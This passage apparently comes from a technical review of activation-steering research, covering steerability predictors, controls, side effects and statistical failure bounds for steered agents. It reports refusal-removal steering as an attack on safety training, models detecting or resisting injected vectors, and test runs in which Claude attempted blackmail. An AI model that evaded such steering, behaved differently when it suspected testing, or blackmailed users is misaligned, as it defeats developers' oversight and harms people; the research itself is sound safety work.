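Braun also looked for properties of the training examples that predict success. Write dᵢ for the difference between the two activations in training pair i, and s for the steering vector, which is the average of the dᵢ. Directional agreement is the average cosine between the differences and the vector:

agreement = average over i of (dᵢ·s) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖s‖)

The differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) average to (1, 0), and so do (1, 3) and (1, −3). Both pairs give the same steering vector, but the agreement is 0.71 for the first pair and 0.32 for the second, where most of each difference cancels out.

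Behaviours with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite effect. A typical activation difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the behaviours that responded best, and more than four times as long for those that responded worst. If all the differences for a behaviour had the same length, agreement would be the inverse of this ratio, or about 0.5 for the best behaviours and under 0.25 for the worst. Steering also tended to work better when the two sets of activations were better separated along the steering direction.

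Braun measured the effects on new questions, but didn't use agreement to predict the result for a new behaviour. Adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts made the differences agree much more, but the resulting vectors steered no better. So a developer who rewrites the prompts to increase agreement may not improve the steering.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested a wider set of predictors on six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 datasets covering personality, truthfulness and safety. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

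SNR = ‖s‖² / (V₊ + V₋)

Here V₊ is the variance of the activations with the behaviour, summed over all components of the activation, and V₋ is the same sum for the activations without it. The ratio is high when the two averages are far apart compared with how much the activations vary around them.

Bhattarai and Alhanai used half of each dataset to build the vector and compute the ratio. On the other half, they measured steerability, the slope of the line relating steering strength to the average score. The ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76 overall and at 0.69 to 0.82 for individual models. Directional agreement correlated almost as strongly, at 0.63 to 0.82, which extends Braun's result beyond the one model he tested. More elaborate measures of the activations' shape correlated less strongly.

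A correlation of 0.76 means that the ratio accounts for about 58% of the variation in steerability. Predicting steerability from the ratio would give errors about 35% smaller than guessing the average every time. Such predictions are useful for discarding weak candidates, but far from precise. Removing differences between datasets lowered the correlation only to 0.74, so the ratio may also help in choosing a layer.

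To find out why the ratio works, they generated artificial activations with a known concept direction and many other features as noise. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference-of-means vector matched the known direction, and only a weak correlation with the number of other active features. A low ratio may therefore mean that the vector is poorly aligned with the concept's direction. But the artificial data was built with a single true direction, and some behaviours may not have one.

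Both studies scored multiple-choice answers, not free text. The steerability slope is an average across prompts, so even predicting it perfectly wouldn't show which prompts a vector fails on.

### Predictions for a single prompt

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, tried to predict the outcome of steering on each prompt from the first few tokens of the steered response. They steered three small models, with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, toward 150 concepts on 50 prompts at many strengths, which gave 1.4 million responses. A language model labelled each response as under-steered if it lacked the concept, over-steered if it no longer answered the prompt coherently, or successful if it expressed the concept and answered coherently. Its labels agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of 600 responses.

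Steering succeeded in only 11% to 23% of responses, depending on the model and method. These figures understate what a well-chosen steering strength can achieve, because they average over all the strengths tried, including many that were too weak or too strong. The range of strengths that worked differed a lot between concepts and somewhat less between prompts. Surface features such as emojis, with success rates of 7% to 15%, were harder to steer than personas or topics.

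For their predictor, they generated up to six tokens with steering, then ran the same tokens through the model without steering. Because the text was identical, any difference between the two sets of activations came from the vector. One of the most informative measurements was how far the change still pointed along the vector v at later layers:

alignment = cosine of (steered activation − unsteered activation) with v

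A classifier built from many small decision trees combined this with measurements such as the size of the change. The researchers scored it by macro-F1, which balances false alarms against missed cases for each of the three outcomes and averages the results (1 is perfect). With difference-of-means vectors, the score was about 0.8 on new prompts for familiar concepts and about 0.72 on 30 concepts absent from the classifier's training data. Outcomes were harder to predict for vectors taken from probes, with scores of 0.65 to 0.74.

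This is the best evidence that success on an individual prompt is predictable, and the test on unseen concepts is fair. Although the classifier recognised 87% to 93% of over-steered responses, it mistook 20% to 37% of successful ones for under-steered. A system that turned steering off wherever the classifier predicted failure would avoid most of the garbled answers but lose at least a fifth of the successes.

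The classifier is more useful for choosing a strength. Fan and colleagues used it to rank the strengths for each prompt by predicted success, then generated full responses for up to 20 of them, stopping at the first that worked. This found a working strength almost as often (98%) as trying every strength, while generating about 11% as many tokens. But the search needs a judge to check each full response, so it can't replace testing.

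### Whether the effect belongs to the named concept

Even a reliable steering effect may have little to do with the concept the vector is named after. The usual control is a random vector of the same length. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) argue in *STEERCHECK* that this control is too easy to beat, and they fixed a stricter set of tests before looking at the results they would use them to evaluate.

They first made the vectors equally disruptive instead of equally long. They measured disruption on neutral prompts, unrelated to the behaviour, by the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering:

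disruption = average over neutral prompts of KL(p without steering ‖ p with steering)

They then set the strength of every vector so that this measure of disruption came to about 0.1. In the toy model, a long vector along the unused number for French text would have no effect on the decision, so outperforming it would not be evidence of anything. Matching disruption avoids such comparisons and prevents researchers from tuning the real vector's strength on the behaviour they want to see.

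The main test used a difference-of-means vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. It raised the score for the truthful answer by 4.23 on average over 128 prompts. Luo and colleagues compared it with 320 vectors of each of three kinds:

| Comparison vectors | Effect that 5% of them exceeded | Number that beat the real vector | Share with a cosine of 0.5 or more with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
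| Random mixtures of the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 | 8% |
| Rebuilt from the same pairs with random signs | 4.12 | 4 | 25% |

The real vector's average effect passed a strict 1% threshold against the first two kinds and narrowly missed it against the third. Reversing the vector changed the score by −3.90, so the effect depends on direction. But random directions had about a quarter of the real vector's effect on average, and comparison vectors with a cosine of only about 0.3 had 73% of it. The evidence suggests that a broad range of directions reduces sycophancy, and doesn't show that the one the researchers computed is special. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that quite different refusal vectors act through the same connections.

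The third comparison has a flaw that Luo and colleagues examine at length. To make each vector, they flipped the sign of each dᵢ at random before averaging, which was meant to remove the concept and keep everything else. Suppose every pair gave exactly the same difference. After rescaling, nearly every rebuilt vector would then be either the real vector or its reverse, so about half of them would match the real vector's effect. The most consistent concept possible would fail the test. With u for the steering direction at length one and rms for the root mean square, they estimate how widely the cosines spread around zero:

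spread of cosines ≈ rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

This is close to Braun's directional agreement, so the control distinguishes vectors least well for the behaviours that steer best. The formula gives 0.61 here, and the measured spread was 0.58. The researchers conclude that anyone using this control should publish the cosines with the test result. In a later experiment, they used equal numbers of plus and minus signs within each block of 16 pairs, which cancels whatever the pairs share.

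They also required the worst-affected prompts to do better than they did under the comparison vectors. The seventh-lowest of the 128 effects was −1.5, so at least seven prompts moved substantially the wrong way, although the average effect was +4.23. The vector failed this requirement against all three kinds of comparison vector, but nobody knows how often the test would detect a real advantage. A vector for continuing English text in French did pass the full set of tests in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and one for removing toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of these three passes holds if the statistical assumption behind the random signs is relaxed slightly.

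The most practical of Luo and colleagues' controls needs no comparison vectors. It tests whether a vector against sycophancy helps when the user is wrong and does no harm when the user is right, as it should. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt with the user right and one with the user wrong, then scored two models in two ways. Steering raised the score for the truth in all four combinations when the user was wrong, so a study that tested only those prompts would have reported four successes. But it lowered that score in three of the four when the user was right. The vector had apparently made the models more likely to contradict the user, whatever the facts.

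Human ratings of the models' written answers differed from the scores for fixed answers. With steering, DeepSeek corrected mistaken users 17 percentage points more often and did no worse with users who were correct. Qwen, the only model to pass on the fixed-answer scores, improved by less than 2 points. These scores can therefore understate or overstate how much steering improves what a model writes. When the researchers built new vectors from a fact-checking dataset and tested them on 1,024 new prompts, accuracy did not reliably improve in any of three models.

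### Whether a model can detect an injected vector

Steering research usually assumes that the model can't tell when someone is editing its activations. If it could, it might behave differently while being steered, which would undermine tests such as the one that removed Claude's suspicion of being tested. In late 2025, Jack Lindsey introduced a way to check this called concept injection, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). A researcher adds a concept's vector to the model's activations, then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Claude models sometimes answered correctly, but not reliably.

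A correct answer is hard to interpret because the vector might make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question, and a model steered toward "bread" is likely to mention bread whether or not it detects anything. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for calling such a result introspection: the model must not be able to answer from cues in the input, and it must represent its own internal states instead of just responding to their effects. They re-examined two kinds of experiment, and neither met the conditions. In one, models had to predict labels derived from their own activations, and classifiers that read only the input did just as well. In the other, models couldn't reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from changes to the prompt, so they may have detected only that something was unusual.

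In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of these experiments in December and repeated several on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection in open models. Shiller does not rule out a real ability in the most advanced models, which outside researchers can't examine in the same way.

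Training can make models much better at detecting injected concepts. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models to report such concepts and tested them on 121 that were not in the training data. Before training, the models detected at most 8% of injections. Afterwards, the best model detected 95.5% and named the right concept 71% of the time, and no model reported an injection when there was none. The ability carried over to vectors built in other ways only if their cosine similarity to the training vectors was above about 0.6. Detection also depended on the strength of the injection. In one model, it rose from almost nothing to over 90% as the strength doubled from 1 to 2.

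Detecting the vector did not help the models resist it. The researchers steered five of the trained models toward wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave the intended wrong answer more often than they had before training. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14% to 40%. This is partly because strong steering made the original models produce gibberish, which doesn't count as the intended wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent. The training also seems to have made the models less robust in general. A model's report that it detects steering is therefore no evidence that it will answer correctly.

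### Whether a model can resist one

A model can also recover from steering without being trained to. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and technical topics while steering them toward something unrelated. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was explaining probability while being steered with a vector for body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation while the vector was still active.

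Such recoveries occurred in 3.8% of Llama-3.3-70B's 4,877 steered responses and in under 1% of the four smaller models' responses. Without steering, none of the models restarted an answer in 7,892 trials. The count includes only recoveries stated in the text, so silent ones could be more common. The counted recoveries were most frequent at medium steering strengths, since weak steering leaves little to correct and strong steering makes the text incoherent.

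The model can apparently restart just from reading its own off-topic text, without detecting the steering vector. When McKenzie and colleagues copied the off-topic openings into unsteered runs, the model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering. About 95% of the unsteered corrections succeeded, compared with about half of those under steering.

The improvement after the restart is harder to explain. Under steering, continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no opening text and 30.4 after an on-topic opening of the same length as the model's own correction. The model's corrected text scored 54.5. Relevant text therefore explains about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the correction's particular wording or from an internal process that counteracts the steering vector. Setting 26 related sparse-autoencoder features to zero reduced the recovery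 rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing random features did not reduce it, so the related features contribute somewhat to recovery.

Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic had a much larger effect, raising the recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. Such an instruction could be a simple defence against someone who tampers with a model's activations. It is also a problem for developers who steer for good reasons, because a line in the system prompt could partly undo their edit. It is unknown how far this applies to safety steering. A vector for body positions produces text that is obviously wrong for the question, but a vector for caution may not produce anything that looks like a mistake.

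### What a developer can know before deployment

Suppose a developer wants a vector that makes an email agent more careful. The developer can use the training activations alone to see which layers look promising, and whether the examples agree so little that the attempt is probably not worth pursuing. If the developer has already trained a predictor on labelled responses from the same model, they can then narrow down the steering strength by generating a few steered tokens per prompt.

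Neither step estimates the share of real emails on which the vector will fail. Estimating it requires test runs that record the effect on each email. These runs should use the agent's actual system prompt and tools, because a single sentence changed Llama's recovery rate fourfold.

The test also has to cover complete rollouts. Braun predicted the scores of single answers, as did Bhattarai and Alhanai, and Fan and colleagues predicted the outcome of ordinary chat responses. None of them tested an agent that reasons and acts over many steps, where an early change in the text can alter everything that follows.

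## What else steering changes: safety, ability and fluency

A vector that works on every test email may still change behaviour that the test doesn't measure. For instance, adding a "calm" vector to Claude reduced blackmail but made the model more sycophantic.

### Why one edit changes several behaviours

One cause is overlap between directions, as with "formal" and "legal" earlier. A more carefully computed vector would reduce this kind of side effect.

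The other cause is that later layers use the same information for several purposes. Suppose a later layer of the toy model also attaches a warning to an answer when the risk number is high. Adding (0, 1) then makes the model decline more requests and attach warnings to more of the ones it accepts. Even a perfect vector couldn't separate these effects, because both depend on the same number.

Steering for one behaviour can also increase a second, even though steering for the second decreases the first. Suppose an activation has two numbers, x and y, and the model's thoroughness increases with x − 0.5y, while its readiness to admit uncertainty increases with y + 0.5x. Steering for thoroughness with (1, 0) makes the model admit more uncertainty, but steering for uncertainty with (0, 1) makes it less thorough. The two vectors are at right angles, so checking only their overlap would suggest no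 side effects. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found the same pattern between thoroughness and admitting uncertainty in Gemma-3-4B.

### One target and eighteen datasets

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to remove refusals of harmful requests, reduce hallucination or reduce social bias, one goal at a time. They tested the steered models on 18 datasets covering nine aspects of safety. Two of their five steering methods ablate a difference of means, one adds a difference of means, and two add the main direction along which the activations vary.

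The score for success on the target is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved, so going from 80% to 90% counts as 50%. Steering worked best at removing refusals, where both ablation methods scored above 50% on Llama and Qwen. Steering to reduce bias scored below 20%, perhaps because the models already did well on those tests.

They measured side effects with a quantity they call entanglement:

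entanglement = √(average over the other datasets of (score with steering − score without)²)

If steering changes four other scores by −10, +2, +2 and +2 points, the entanglement is √(112/4), or about 5.3 points. The table gives the average across models and methods, in percentage points, and leaves out political views.

| Behaviour affected | Removing refusals | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
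|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours, such as sycophancy | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Honesty | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | target | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | target |
| Refusal | target | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The largest averages come from removing refusals, which is an attack on a model's safety training. The other two columns cover steering that a developer might use to improve a model, and their averages are much smaller. Some individual effects were still severe. Across all the experiments, scores on social behaviours fell by as much as 76%, and steering against hallucination shifted political answers by up to 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another.

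The social behaviours are also the hardest to measure. Each has a test set of about 110 prompts, and the GPT-4o judge agrees with human raters less closely than the other tests' judges do. Siu and colleagues therefore treat those results as trends, not precise measurements.

They also checked whether the changes were good or bad. Of 990 deviations outside the target behaviour, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. Harmful changes were 52% of the total but 84.3% of the squared change, because squaring gives large changes much more weight. In the four-score example above, only one change in four is harmful, yet it contributes 100 of the 112 squared points, or 89%. If all 990 deviations had equal weight, a typical harmful change was nearly twice as large as a typical beneficial one. So steering often improves other behaviours by accident, but its large side effects are usually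 harmful.

The side effects depend on the method as well as the goal. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama to invent fewer facts, one method also reduced answers that contradict the supplied text, while another increased them. Steering Llama toward better moral judgement raised its score by up to 21%, but two of the most effective methods also made it more biased and more likely to invent facts. Siu and colleagues suggest that overlapping features may explain these side effects, though they did not test this.

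Steering hardly changed reasoning, even on questions about long documents, where no score moved by more than 6.1 points. A developer who checked only reasoning benchmarks would have missed most of the side effects. These benchmarks are multiple-choice, so they may also miss damage that appears only when a model has to write out its reasoning.

### How far a model can be steered before its abilities suffer

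In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) treats steering as the problem of changing behaviour as much as possible for a fixed loss of ability. The November 2026 study covers four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Raj used difference-of-means vectors to increase and decrease each behaviour in each model, which gives 56 cases.

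For each behaviour, Raj first chose the layer where steering had the most effect. He then tried several strengths and measured accuracy on three protected benchmarks of knowledge, science and common sense. For each benchmark he computed a lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy, a pessimistic estimate that allows for chance in the choice of questions. The margin is the worst of the three:

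margin = smallest of the three lower bounds on (accuracy with steering − accuracy without)

A steering strength is acceptable if the margin is no lower than −1, −3 or −5 percentage points, depending on the budget. Raj picked the acceptable strength with the largest effect on behaviour and tested it on new questions without further tuning.

This rule is conservative. Suppose steering changes 100 of 1,500 answers, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Measured accuracy stays the same, but the lower bound on the change in accuracy is more than one point below zero, so that steering strength fails a one-point budget. Some of the failures at that budget may therefore reflect the size of the test rather than a real loss.

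| Allowed loss | Cases with a usable strength, of 56 | Cases that passed again on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

To pass again, a setting had to keep both its effect on behaviour and its accuracy on all three benchmarks. At one point, 23 of the 24 settings kept their effect on behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the allowed loss of accuracy. Overall, the average effect on behaviour barely changed, from 12.5 percentage points of answer probability during selection to 12.4 on new questions.

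The usable range depended on the behaviour, the direction of steering, the layer and the model. The best layers were between 35% and 52% of the way through the two Llama models and Mistral, but between 63% and 70% of the way through Qwen. At three points, 12 of Qwen's 14 settings passed when tested on new questions, compared with 8 of Mistral's 14. A strength that is safe in one model is therefore only a starting point for finding a safe strength in another.

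Raj then tested the three-point settings on abilities outside the benchmarks used to set the strength limit, and found that the limit protected these much less. Accuracy on GSM8K, where models write out their working, fell by 10.2 points on average. With only 64 problems, the fall was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and it rose most where steering was strongest relative to the activations.

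Results on free text were mixed too. A language-model judge rated the steered answers from 0 to 4 for how much they showed the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering changed sycophancy as intended, but hallucination increased whichever way Raj steered, even though the same settings had been chosen for their effect on multiple-choice answers. In 12 of 288 comparisons, Llama 3.1 also produced at least one answer that never ended, which a test with one-letter answers can't reveal.

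### Fifteen measures and a comparison with prompting

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) presents SteerScope, an evaluation suite that compares steering with its alternatives on the same tasks. Each task is to bring a given concept into responses, as in AxBench. The suite covers 23 methods, 500 concepts and two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

One of its 15 metrics measures how clearly the concept appears, on a scale from 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects: fluency, relevance to the instruction, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, following precise instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The other three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the number and choice of training examples. Yang and colleagues rescale each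 side effect by the range of its metric and average them:

composite side effect = average over the 11 metrics of (loss compared with the unsteered model / range of the metric)

A composite of 0.10 means an average loss of a tenth of the range.

Any activation method that expressed the concept more clearly than a good prompt also had larger side effects. The strongest competitor to prompting was a version of the prompt-imitating method from *Steer Like the LLM*. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite scores of 0.11 and 0.12. Trained methods generally offered a better trade-off than untrained ones such as difference of means, and for most methods side effects grew with steering strength.

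The result doesn't depend much on weighting the eleven metrics equally. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, and in over 99.8% of them nothing beat the prompt on both counts. When they concentrated the weight on a few metrics, that share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. A developer who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore find a vector that beats the prompt.

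The next table shows some of the results for Gemma-2-2B. Relevance is also scored from 0 to 2. The last column shows how much of the combined gain in concept, relevance and fluency remained when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Combined gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
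| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 92% |
| Steering trained to imitate a prompt | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 66% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |

The difference-of-means vector introduced the concept about as well in the other languages as in English, but it reduced relevance by more than twice as much. If only the concept had been measured, the vector would have appeared to generalise successfully.

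The task itself causes some loss of relevance, because mentioning an unrelated concept takes a response off its subject. But the prompt also has to make the model mention the concept, and it lost much less relevance. Yang and colleagues steered at layer 20 in both models for every single-layer method. Layer 20 is 77% of the way through the smaller model, deeper than any layer Raj selected, so some vectors might have done better at another layer. The prompt still did better in the larger model, where layer 20 is 48% of the way through.

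### Predicting side effects before steering

Testing every vector on every behaviour takes a lot of computation. In their August 2026 study, Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 steered responses per model to measure how vectors for some 50 behaviours affect 67 behaviours. They used Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and another language model scored every response, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

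On average, each vector significantly changed 22 to 33 other behaviours, depending on the model. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths tested, whereas random directions moved scores by about 0.007. About 64% of the variation came from one pattern, in which many vectors made the model either terser or more expansive, with more initiative, examples and explanation. But about half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged after the researchers removed this pattern.

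Their forecast uses only ordinary, unsteered text. For each behaviour j, they train a linear probe rⱼ to predict its score from the activations at a later layer. They also fit a matrix W that predicts the activation at that layer from the activation at the layer where steering would take place. If vᵢ is the steering vector for behaviour i, then:

predicted effect of steering i on j = rⱼ · (Wvᵢ)

In the example with x and y, W would leave the vector unchanged, the probe for thoroughness would be (1, −0.5), and the probe for uncertainty would be (0.5, 1). The formula would then predict both side effects and their opposite signs.

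On real models, the forecast is modestly accurate. For a behaviour whose steering effects were not yet known, the predicted ranking of side effects correlated with the measured ranking at 0.35 to 0.39. Predictions based on the overlap between steering vectors correlated at 0.14 to 0.28. Because the measurements are noisy, even a perfect forecast would reach only 0.83 to 0.91. These figures cover only the behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably. Across all 67 behaviours, the forecast's correlation was 0.22 to 0.30.

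Ong and colleagues also looked at the tenth of side effects that the forecast predicted would be largest. The forecast got the direction of change right for 68% to 78% of them, while always guessing the more common direction would have been right for 50% to 58%. But that tenth included only about a fifth of the side effects that turned out to be largest. A developer could therefore use the forecast to decide what to test first, but not to rule out large side effects elsewhere.

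Ranking behaviours by how much other vectors had changed them identified the largest side effects more accurately than the forecast did, because some behaviours are sensitive to almost any vector. The ranking requires earlier steering experiments on the same model, which a team that steers often would already have.

All of these scores depend on the judge. A second language model mostly agreed with it, but when one of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the researcher and the judge agreed closely enough to meet the team's standard for only four behaviours.

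### Is overlap with a safety direction a useful warning?

Before deployment, a developer can quickly compute the cosine between a new steering vector and the refusal direction. Ong and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether a cosine near zero means that the vector won't weaken the model's safety.

The paper's own results are evidence against using a vector's cosine with the refusal direction to judge its safety. For 26 vectors on Gemma-3-4B, this cosine's correlation with the measured effect on refusal was 0.01, 0.24 and 0.05 in three versions of the test. With so few vectors, the test could have missed a modest relationship, but a check this weak would not justify calling a vector safe. Across all pairs of behaviours, overlap explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, or 23% after the best of several adjustments.

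Cosine similarity is also symmetric, but side effects often differ depending on which of two behaviours is steered. In 18% to 26% of the pairs where each behaviour significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs, so no symmetric measure of overlap could predict both correctly.

Overlap gives some indication of a side effect's direction, but little of its size. Raj steered each of his seven behaviours while measuring the other six, at seven depths in four models. The cosine correlated at 0.29 with the side effect when both kept their signs, but at only 0.04 when he compared sizes alone. In Ong and colleagues' data, the cosine predicted the direction of the side effects it ranked largest almost as well as their own forecast did, and the difference was not statistically significant. A high cosine is therefore a reason to test for a particular side effect, though the test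 is still worth running when the cosine is low.

### What reduces side effects, and what remains

The simplest way to reduce side effects is to limit the steering strength. By default, Siu and colleagues rejected any setting that shifted the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. When they dropped this limit, steering against refusal and hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. With the limit in place, no setting of one ablation method could remove Gemma's refusals. Many side effects can remain even when strength is limited. Ong and colleagues kept every vector within a range where the text stayed fluent and still found more than 20 side effects per vector.

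Another option is to steer fewer tokens. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, decided at random, for each token, whether to add the vector. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering half of the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxic text from steering every token. When steering toward fear or sadness, they had to steer up to 70% of tokens to keep over 75% of the effect, which is close to proportional. In their fluency test on Gemma-2 2B, perplexity and repetition both rose as they steered more tokens.

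Weaker steering at every token might work as well as steering fewer tokens, or better. In the simplified theory described earlier, halving a small strength at every token cuts the harm to text prediction to a quarter, whereas steering only half of the tokens cuts it to a half. Eshraghi and colleagues held the strength fixed in their main comparison, so that comparison doesn't show which approach is better. They measured only the target behaviour and fluency, so their results don't show whether steering fewer tokens protects honesty or safety.

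There is less evidence that preserving activation length helps. Eshraghi and colleagues applied it in all their steering runs along with two other corrections, so they can't isolate its effect. SteerScope includes a rotation method that keeps the length fixed, but it is one of the training-free methods, which generally had worse trade-offs. As described earlier, Aparin and Gaintseva found little benefit from preserving length.

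Conditional steering has the best measured results. It adds the vector only when the prompt's activations resemble those of the prompts the vector is meant for. When Siu and colleagues replaced the KL limit with this condition, steering removed refusals as effectively as it did with no limit, and entanglement stayed close to its level with the limit. For hallucination, conditional steering was usually the most effective setting and added little entanglement.

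It did worse on bias because the prompts about bias were too similar to the ordinary prompts used to set the condition, so the vector was often active when it shouldn't have been. Even an accurate condition prevents side effects only on prompts where the vector stays off. With conditional steering against hallucination, Llama still complied with more harmful requests, showed more explicit bias and did worse on moral judgement. Similarly, an email agent steered with a "calm" vector only in tense situations could still become more sycophantic in those situations.

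## What a tested guarantee would have to state

Limiting the steering strength or steering only on certain prompts can make an edit less harmful, but a developer can't learn from either how often the agent will fail. Raj warns against reading his limits on lost accuracy as guarantees of safety in deployment.

Steering research offers three easily confused kinds of evidence about failures. An average effect shows that an edit reduced failures on the tested prompts. A statistical bound gives the highest failure rate compatible with the test results, for inputs drawn the same way. A proof covers every input in a stated set, including untested ones. For example, the blackmail result for Claude's "calm" vector is a large average effect. If it rests on 50 runs, the statistical bound on the failure rate is 5.8%. No proof exists.

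### The terms to fix

In *Representation Without Control* (2026), researchers failed to control a model's risk-taking with a difference-of-means vector. They tie this result to one model (Gemma 3 4B), one layer (18) and one token position, since another layer might have worked. A claim of success needs the same limits. For an email agent, a usable guarantee might read like this:

| Term | Example |
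|---|---|
| Model | a dated snapshot, with its system prompt and tools |
| Edit | the vector, its layer, its strength and the tokens it applies to |
| Inputs | emails drawn at random from the company's traffic in March |
| Failure | the agent sends or deletes something without permission |
| Grader | two people who read every log |
| Failure rate | at most 1 run in 1,000 |
| Confidence | 95% |

A 95% confidence level means that if researchers repeated the whole test many times, the stated bound would be too low in at most 5% of the repetitions.

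*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that uses a proof checker to select answers to maths problems. Its guarantee covers the whole pipeline, from generating candidate answers to choosing one, with every part held fixed. By the same logic, a developer who rewrites a steered agent's system prompt would have to test the agent again.

### Counting clean runs

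If an agent fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 180 | 1.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| about 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

A single failure in 30,000 runs raises the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000, and bringing it back to 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 runs in total, with no further failures. Even an agent whose true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure.

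The runs must also be independent samples of the inputs that matter. The 180 unedited runs in which Claude never attempted blackmail used six versions of one prompt, so the 1.7% bound applies to an even mix of those six. If the six were a random sample of such prompts, the share of similar prompts that regularly lead to blackmail could be as high as 39% (1 − 0.05^(1/6)).

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for tests of this kind. In one example, the user supplies a graph that links similar harmful questions. The program draws random paths through the graph, turns each path into a conversation and counts the unsafe conversations. It then applies the Clopper-Pearson method, which extends the formula above to any number of failures. Another test showed with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information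 under a stated distribution of adversarial prompts. It takes far fewer runs to show that a failure is common than to show that it is rare.

Chaudhary and colleagues think statistical bounds are the strongest guarantees possible for deployed models. They argue that proofs starting from the weights don't scale to current models, and that some local failures are inevitable across so many possible inputs. If they are right, no one can prove that a chatbot never fails, because the claim would be false.

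### When the bound lapses

A bound applies only to inputs that could have been sampled for the test. If the bound is 1.7% and 10% of live emails are of a kind absent from the test, the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1.7% + 10%, or about 11.5%. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about one subject, either politics or language-processing research, and tested them on the other. Among the nine cases with a clear effect on the original subject, the median vector kept 46.5% of that effect. Attackers create a more severe shift because they look for inputs on which the edit fails.

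Tuning on the test cases also invalidates the bound. Suppose a developer tries 20 steering strengths, each with a true failure rate of 6%, on 50 runs each. Any one strength has a 4.5% chance of showing no failures, but if the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 shows none is about 60%. The developer would then report a bound of 5.8%, which is below the true rate. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) states more generally that meeting a target on the calibration data does not by itself justify a bound for the population when the same data were used to choose the setting.

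The study of maths answers uses two remedies. One is to divide the permitted 5% error among all the settings tried (a Bonferroni correction). With 20 strengths, each must pass at 0.25%, which takes 100 clean runs instead of 50 to reach the same 5.8% bound. The other is to choose the setting on one set of data and test it on another. In one experiment, this second method produced a certificate on only 12 of 20 random splits of the data, so whether a system passes can depend on the split.

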